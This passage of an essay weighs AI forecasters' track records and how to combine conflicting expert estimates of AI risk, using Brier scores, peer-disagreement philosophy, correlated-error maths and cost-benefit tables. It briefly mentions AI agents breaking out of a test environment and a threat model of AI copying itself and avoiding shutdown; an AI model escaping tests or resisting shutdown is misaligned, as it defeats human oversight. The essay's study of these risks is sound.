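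Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he hedged between the old pace and the new one, but the new pace lasted. He also misjudged how scores rise. If a score doubles from 2% to 4% in some period, the same rate of growth would take it from 10% to 20% in an equal period, not to 12%. Small gains on a hard test can therefore be an early sign of large ones.

A forecast can also be wrong when most of its reasoning is right. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power AGI would need and when developers could afford it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits her with foreseeing that more computing power would drive progress, and says her assumptions mostly held up better than her critics'. But her central estimate for AGI's arrival, in the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late. An expert may therefore deserve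 trust about what drives progress but not about when AGI will arrive.

Some forecasts have been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, almost exactly the actual score of 40.7%. The median was too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where forecasters predicted 62% and the actual score was 82%. These forecasters had an easier task than most, because they were predicting only about a year ahead and a new model had already raised the FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%.

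Others expected too much. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent within three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. They had helped write the scenario, so they were grading their own work, but they published a result that went against them. Even this scenario underestimated how much AI companies would earn. It had the largest one earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

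Todd also chose which forecasts to review, and many of them concern mathematics, programming and the companies that sell AI. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have had large effects on economic growth or employment. The record since 2022 is a good reason to expect progress sooner than most forecasters do in work that software can check, but a much weaker reason to expect household robots sooner. Forecasters also don't always expect AI too late. Simon and Minsky expected it too soon, and moving their forecasts earlier would have made them less accurate.

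This evidence favours Hinton and Bengio over LeCun on how quickly AI would improve at intellectual work. It doesn't help us judge who is right about control, because hardly anyone has made testable forecasts about it.

### Scoring one forecast

The LEAP panel's question about the Millennium Prize problems shows how scoring works. The experts estimated the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of the problems by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040, and their estimates for 2040 varied widely.

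Before scoring the answers, someone has to check that the Riemann proof counts. The question requires credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, that a solution was found by AI or by people with substantial help from AI. If people found it with AI's help, most of a panel of five specialists must agree that the AI-assisted part is original, important and unlikely to have been possible without AI. Claude's share of the work would very probably pass, since Levent Alpöge hasn't yet mastered parts of it.

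The institute's president, Martin Bridson, called the proof "an announcement of historic significance", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). But The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reports that the institute hasn't decided whether to award the prize, because its rules date from what Bridson calls a "pre-AI era". The institute also requires a publication and a wait of at least two years before it considers an award, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). LEAP's question requires only credible reports of a solution, not a prize. If the organisers waited for a prize anyway, the same proof could count as a no for 2027 and a yes for 2040.

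A small change in the question's wording could reverse the result. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires an AI "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed journal. The Riemann proof doesn't meet the first requirement because Alpöge directed the search. OpenAI has also announced an AI solution to another of the seven problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, so the answer to LEAP's question is likely to be yes even if there is some difficulty over the Riemann proof.

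The usual way to score such a forecast is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability that the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible score, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the answer is yes, the results for 2040 are:

| Forecast | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 81% (lowest in the most confident quarter) | (0.81 − 1)² | 0.04 |
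| 60% (median) | (0.60 − 1)² | 0.16 |
| 30% (highest in the most doubtful quarter) | (0.30 − 1)² | 0.49 |

Todd's own forecast for the end of 2027 was 7%, which would score 0.86 if the organisers count the proof by then. He was more optimistic than most about AI in general.

One question can't show who forecasts well. Suppose 30% was the best estimate anyone could have made in 2025. Over many such questions, a forecaster who said 30% each time would average a score of 0.21, and one who said 81% would average 0.47, which is worse. Yet the forecaster who said 81% would score better on three questions in ten, and this could be one of them.

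A yes is 2.7 times as likely if the 81% forecast is right as it is if the 30% forecast is right. After a yes, someone who had thought the two forecasters equally likely to have the right probability should put 73% on the optimist, which is a noticeable change but far from proof. More questions help only if their answers don't all depend on the same thing. A forecaster who expected rapid progress in mathematics would have done well on FrontierMath, the Olympiad and the Millennium problems, but those results are closer to one success than three. The three winners have published too few forecasts with both a probability and a date to be compared this way.

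## How to combine opposing expert views and act on them

We can't yet tell from track records which of the three winners to follow, so a reader who wants an opinion has to combine theirs. Philosophers have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which two people disagree and neither has any reason to think the other is less well informed or worse at judging the question. They ask how far each of these "epistemic peers" should move toward the other's view.

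### Splitting the difference

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines five friends splitting a restaurant bill. One works out in her head that each owes $43, and another gets $45. The two have done this many times, and when they disagreed, each was right about equally often. Neither is tired or has drunk more wine than the other. Christensen thinks the first diner should now consider the two answers about equally likely. To judge who probably made the mistake, she needs reasons that don't depend on the disputed calculation, so she can't argue that her friend must have slipped because the answer is $43.

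In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) calls this the equal-weight view and defends it with an example in which two friends judge a long series of horse races. If one of them could reasonably be 70% confident of being right whenever they disagreed, then after 100 disagreements he could conclude, without learning any of the results, that he had been right about 70 times and was clearly the better judge. Elga considers this absurd and concludes that the friend can't be entitled to more than 50% confidence.

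The view doesn't require people to take every answer seriously. If the second diner had said $450, more than the whole bill, the first could dismiss that answer, because comparing a share with the total is much more reliable than mental arithmetic, and the second diner evidently hadn't made that comparison. Hinton and LeCun may each find the other's opinion about as absurd as the $450 answer, but nobody has an equally simple way to check whether AI could escape human control.

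Another problem with the equal-weight view is that philosophers who are one another's peers disagree about it. By its own standard, anyone who accepts it should therefore become less sure of it, as Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*. This doesn't refute the view, but it is a reason not to apply it mechanically.

### What the evidence still counts for

Kelly's *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* rejects the equal-weight view, on which two equally qualified people who disagree should split the difference. Suppose two people have the same evidence, which supports 20% confidence in a claim. One arrives at 20% and the other at 80%. If they split the difference, both end up at 50%, so the person who judged the evidence correctly has to move as far as the one who misjudged it. Two people can also make errors in the same direction. If the evidence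 supports 30% but they say 70% and 90%, averaging takes them to 80%, and each may feel that the other has confirmed a belief neither had good reason to hold.

Kelly therefore wants people to count both the original evidence and the fact that others read it differently. The opinions can still matter a great deal. A mathematician with a valid proof should lose confidence in it if one colleague after another, each consulted separately, finds it unsound. (Today the mathematician could run it through a proof checker, but the winners' arguments about AI can't be settled that way.)

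Kelly's view gives more guidance to the winners, who know the evidence at first hand, than to people who can't evaluate it. Kelly accepts that someone who knows only that two equally well-informed people say 80% and 20% can do no better than 50%. Most readers are between these two extremes. They can't judge whether predicting abstract representations beats predicting pixels, but they can understand why a machine might resist being switched off, and they can see that AI agents have broken out of a test environment. The more of an argument they can check themselves, the less they need to average the experts' estimates.

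### Do the winners have to treat one another as peers?

Even if the equal-weight view is right, Hinton and LeCun may not have to meet in the middle. Elga explains why with the example of two friends, Ann and Beth, at opposite ends of the political spectrum. They disagree about abortion, but also about whether people have souls and whether rights are central to ethics. Before abortion comes up, Ann already thinks Beth is wrong about most of the questions connected with it, so she doesn't expect Beth to be as likely as she is to get this one right, however clever and honest Beth may be. A multiplication problem is different, because people can judge how good a friend is at multiplication without taking a position on the answer.

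The winners' disagreement is more like Ann and Beth's than the one over the restaurant bill. LeCun thinks Hinton is wrong about what language models can become, how soon, and what the attack on Hugging Face showed. Hinton could say the same about LeCun. So each has grounds to expect the other to be wrong about control, even before hearing his argument.

Ann and Beth could each try to set aside the whole cluster of disputed questions and ask how reliable the other is in general. Elga thinks this fails because they would have so little common ground left that Ann would have no definite opinion of Beth's judgment. But he adds that people who share most of their outlook must give each other's views significant weight. The three winners agree about how neural networks learn, most of what those networks lacked in 2021, and whether machines can surpass people, so they should probably defer to one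 another more than they do in public.

An outsider with no firm opinion on language models has no such reason to discount either side. Elga's point also explains why experts so often regard people who agree with them as their peers. Hinton and Bengio can easily respect each other's judgment on AI risk because they already agree on the surrounding questions.

### Why two against one is weak evidence

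Suppose the three winners are each right two times in three on questions like whether AI is a serious danger, and a reader starts out undecided. Hinton's yes makes the odds two to one in favour, and LeCun's no brings them back to even. What Bengio's yes adds depends on how he arrived at it:

- If he reached it entirely on his own, the odds return to two to one, or 67%.
- If he simply adopted Hinton's opinion, his yes adds nothing, and the reader stays at 50%.
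- If there was an even chance that he would follow Hinton regardless, he would agree with Hinton 83% of the time when Hinton is right and 67% of the time when Hinton is wrong. His agreement then multiplies the odds by only 1.25, which gives 56%.

So even on the most generous assumption, the majority among the three moves an undecided reader only to 67%. In this example, LeCun's dissent counts in full even if he also tends to go along with old colleagues, because if he disagrees despite that tendency, he must have been thinking for himself.

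Larger groups have the same problem. If n people make equally accurate estimates with unrelated errors, the average of their estimates has an error variance n times smaller than one person's. If their errors tend to go in the same direction, the average improves much less. With a correlation of r between any two people's errors (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical), the group is worth this many independent people:

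effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If 100 people's errors have a correlation (r) of 0.3, they count as 100 / 30.7, or about 3, independent people. A million such people would also count as about 3, because the result can never exceed 1/r. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) also explains that an additional expert whose errors resemble those of the others usually adds very little.

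Nobody knows r for AI researchers, because measuring it would take many forecasts whose outcomes are known. But it is probably well above zero for the three winners, who are longtime colleagues. All three were right about neural networks when few others were, so they may all expect too much from the technology. So when they agree, as they do that machines can surpass people, their views count as fewer than three independent opinions.

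Hinton and Bengio reasoned more separately about the danger of AI, though not independently. If the correlation between their errors were 0.5, their two opinions would count as about 1.3 independent ones. LeCun saw the same progress and drew the opposite conclusion.

### Averaging probabilities

Many people want a single number, and how they combine the experts' estimates can matter as much as which experts they ask. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe at 20%, 10% and 0.01%. The simple average is about 10%.

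Another method averages the odds instead. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the three forecasts become 0.25, 0.111 and 0.0001. Their geometric mean, here the cube root of their product, is about 0.014. Converted back into a probability, that is 1.4%, about a seventh of the plain average. Most of the difference comes from the third forecaster:

| Third forecast | Plain average | Geometric mean of odds |
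|---|---|---|
| None (first two only) | 15% | 14% |
| 0.01% | 10% | 1.4% |
| 0.0001% | 10% | 0.3% |
| 0% | 10% | 0% |

The plain average makes sense if one of the three is right and nobody knows which. Each estimate (20%, 10% and close to zero) then has a one-in-three chance of being the true risk, which gives 10% overall. The result is almost the same whether the sceptic says one in ten thousand or one in a million.

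The geometric mean makes sense if each forecast is a rough measurement of the same quantity, and a forecaster is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. A very small number is then informative. Another advantage is that the method gives the same result whether people combine their forecasts before or after learning something new. If new evidence doubles everyone's odds, the geometric mean becomes 2.7% either way, while the plain average becomes 17% if the forecasters update first and 18% if they combine first.

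For AI risk, the choice depends mainly on whether the sceptic's tiny number is well founded. Someone who has studied thousands of similar cases can tell 0.01% from 0.0001%, but nobody has studied even one case of AI more capable than people. That favours the plain average, or at least a method that doesn't let a single extreme forecast decide the result, but it doesn't make the 20% more trustworthy. Elga says the equal-weight view doesn't generally amount to simple averaging, because an adviser can be a peer on one question and not on another.

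### Eight weeks of argument

Averaging takes experts' opinions as they are, but experts might agree more if they talked for long enough. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, tested this in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts.

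For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and debated in an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other side. On these calls, both people had to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Neither group's estimates changed much. The median sceptic's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them credited policymakers' response rather than anything the sceptics had said. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were starting to pay attention. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the two groups still disagreed, because by the end each could state the other's main arguments much as the other did.

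The participants also looked for "cruxes", events that would change their minds if they happened by 2030. These are the median answers to some of the questions, with the concerned group's first and the sceptics' second:

| Event by 2030 | Chance that it happens | Risk of catastrophe if it does | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid being switched off | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 23% / 0.1% |
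| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% | 32% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | 17% / 0.02% |
| Major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.2% | 19% / 0.12% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 0.12% | 24% / 0.1% |
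| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year | 25% / 10% | 25% / 0.1% | 25% / 0.1% |

Learning the answer to the question about METR would be expected to bring the two sides closest together, but it would narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. A yes would raise the median sceptic's estimate of the risk tenfold, but that sceptic saw only a 1% chance of a yes. This is partly because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

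The attack on Hugging Face is relevant to this question but does not settle it, because breaking out of a test does not show that agents can survive on their own while people try to shut them down.

Both groups thought the results in the mathematics row were unlikely by 2030, and AI has since produced them. By their own answers, this should make almost no difference to the sceptics and leave the concerned group slightly less worried. They gave most of these answers in ten minutes or less, so the exact figures mean little. But the answers suggest that people can be badly surprised by what AI can do without changing their opinion about its dangers.

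For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned would be swayed mainly by AI safety researchers, and the sceptics by superforecasters. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that participants would see a change of mind by someone they trust as a sign of important new evidence. That is sensible, but it can make opinions correlated, and if everyone in a group waits for the others, the whole group may be slow to change its view.

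The two sides agreed on more than their forecasts of disaster by 2100 suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields before 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. For a wider range of disasters over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or well-being, the sceptics gave 30% and the concerned participants 40%. But they differed over speed, with the median concerned participant expecting AI to displace people as the main force shaping the future by 2045 and the median sceptic by 2450.

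They also started from different assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone is very hard. The concerned group pointed out that many large animals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, reached their continent. These assumptions are not about AI, so news about AI does little to change them.

Rosenberg and colleagues chose only 22 people, and chose them because they disagreed, so the study can't show how often experts in general persuade one another. Most of the sceptics were forecasters rather than AI researchers like LeCun. But the study gives some reason to doubt that the winners would agree if they talked for long enough.

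### When the probability matters and when it doesn't

People who can't agree on a probability may still agree on what to do. Hinton's comparison with a bus that has a 10% chance of crashing works because refusing to board costs so little. In general, a precaution is worth taking if

p × f × L > C

where p is the chance of disaster, f is the share of that risk the precaution removes, L is the loss if disaster strikes, and C is what the precaution costs. Suppose that waiting for a safe bus takes ten minutes, and a fatal crash would cost the passenger 40 years of life, or about 21 million minutes. Waiting is then worthwhile if the chance of a fatal crash is more than about one in two million. Hinton's 10% is far above that, and so is 0.01%, so the passenger doesn't need to know which is right. But if the bus is the only way to get to hospital, and the passenger has a 30% chance of dying without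 treatment, boarding may be the better choice even at 10%.

AI policies range from ones that resemble a ten-minute wait to ones that resemble missing the hospital. The table below compares two invented policies. A catastrophe costs a million units. Compulsory safety tests cost 10 units and remove a fifth of the risk, while a long halt to development costs 20,000 units and removes half. Each figure is the cost of the policy plus the expected cost of the remaining risk, and the probabilities are the plain average, the geometric mean and the sceptic's forecast from the earlier example:

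| Policy | Risk of 10% | Risk of 1.4% | Risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100,000 | 14,000 | 100 |
| Safety tests | 80,010 | **11,210** | **90** |
| Long halt | **70,000** | 27,000 | 20,050 |

The tests beat doing nothing in every column, so people whose risk estimates differ a thousandfold can all support them. The halt is the best policy at 10% and the worst at 1.4%. It becomes better than the tests at about 6.7%, which lies between the results of the two averaging methods. Anyone arguing for or against a halt therefore has to defend a probability estimate, which someone who wants only cheap tests mostly doesn't have to do.

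One of the sceptics in the 2023 study made a similar point, saying that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response because both were "too damn high". That is true of measures with small downsides, but it would not be true of a measure with downsides as large as those of the halt in the table.

Bengio argues for precaution because the worst outcome would be so bad and so permanent. He has said that even a 1% chance of a catastrophe such as extinction is unacceptable. He would rather risk an unnecessary rule, which a government can repeal, than an extinction, which nobody can undo. This is a good reason to act before the evidence is complete, but it doesn't settle how much to give up. If the possible loss is large enough, the same reasoning seems to justify almost any sacrifice for almost any risk, including risks from causes other than AI.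 Anyone choosing precautions still has to estimate how well each one would work and what people would have to give up for it.

LeCun and Huang can be read as arguing about those costs as well as the probability. LeCun opposed California's SB 1047 partly because he expected it to discourage companies from releasing open models. Huang has argued that gloomy predictions scare off investment that could make AI safer. In the example, if the tests had side effects worth another 100 units, they would no longer be worthwhile at a risk of 0.01%, but they still would be at any risk above 0.055%. This argument against cheap rules therefore holds only if the risk is tiny, the side effects are large, or the rules don't work.

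Alarm can do harm. If medical schools had followed Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists, hospitals would have been left short of them. False reassurance does harm too, and the harm would be far greater if Hinton is right about extinction. LeCun could also argue that some rules increase the danger. If strict licensing left one company in control of the most advanced AI, and that company made a serious mistake, there might be no one else who could correct it. In that case f would be negative, and a higher estimate of the risk would make the rule look worse.

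Some measures may be acceptable to both sides. Constantin reports that Huang, in the interview in which he dismissed Hinton's predictions, said AI labs that lack control should not ship their products. This is close to the principle behind the licensing agency Hinton wants, and people can accept it without choosing between the 10% and 0.01% estimates. Someone still has to decide whether a lab has control, and Hinton would not leave that decision to the lab.
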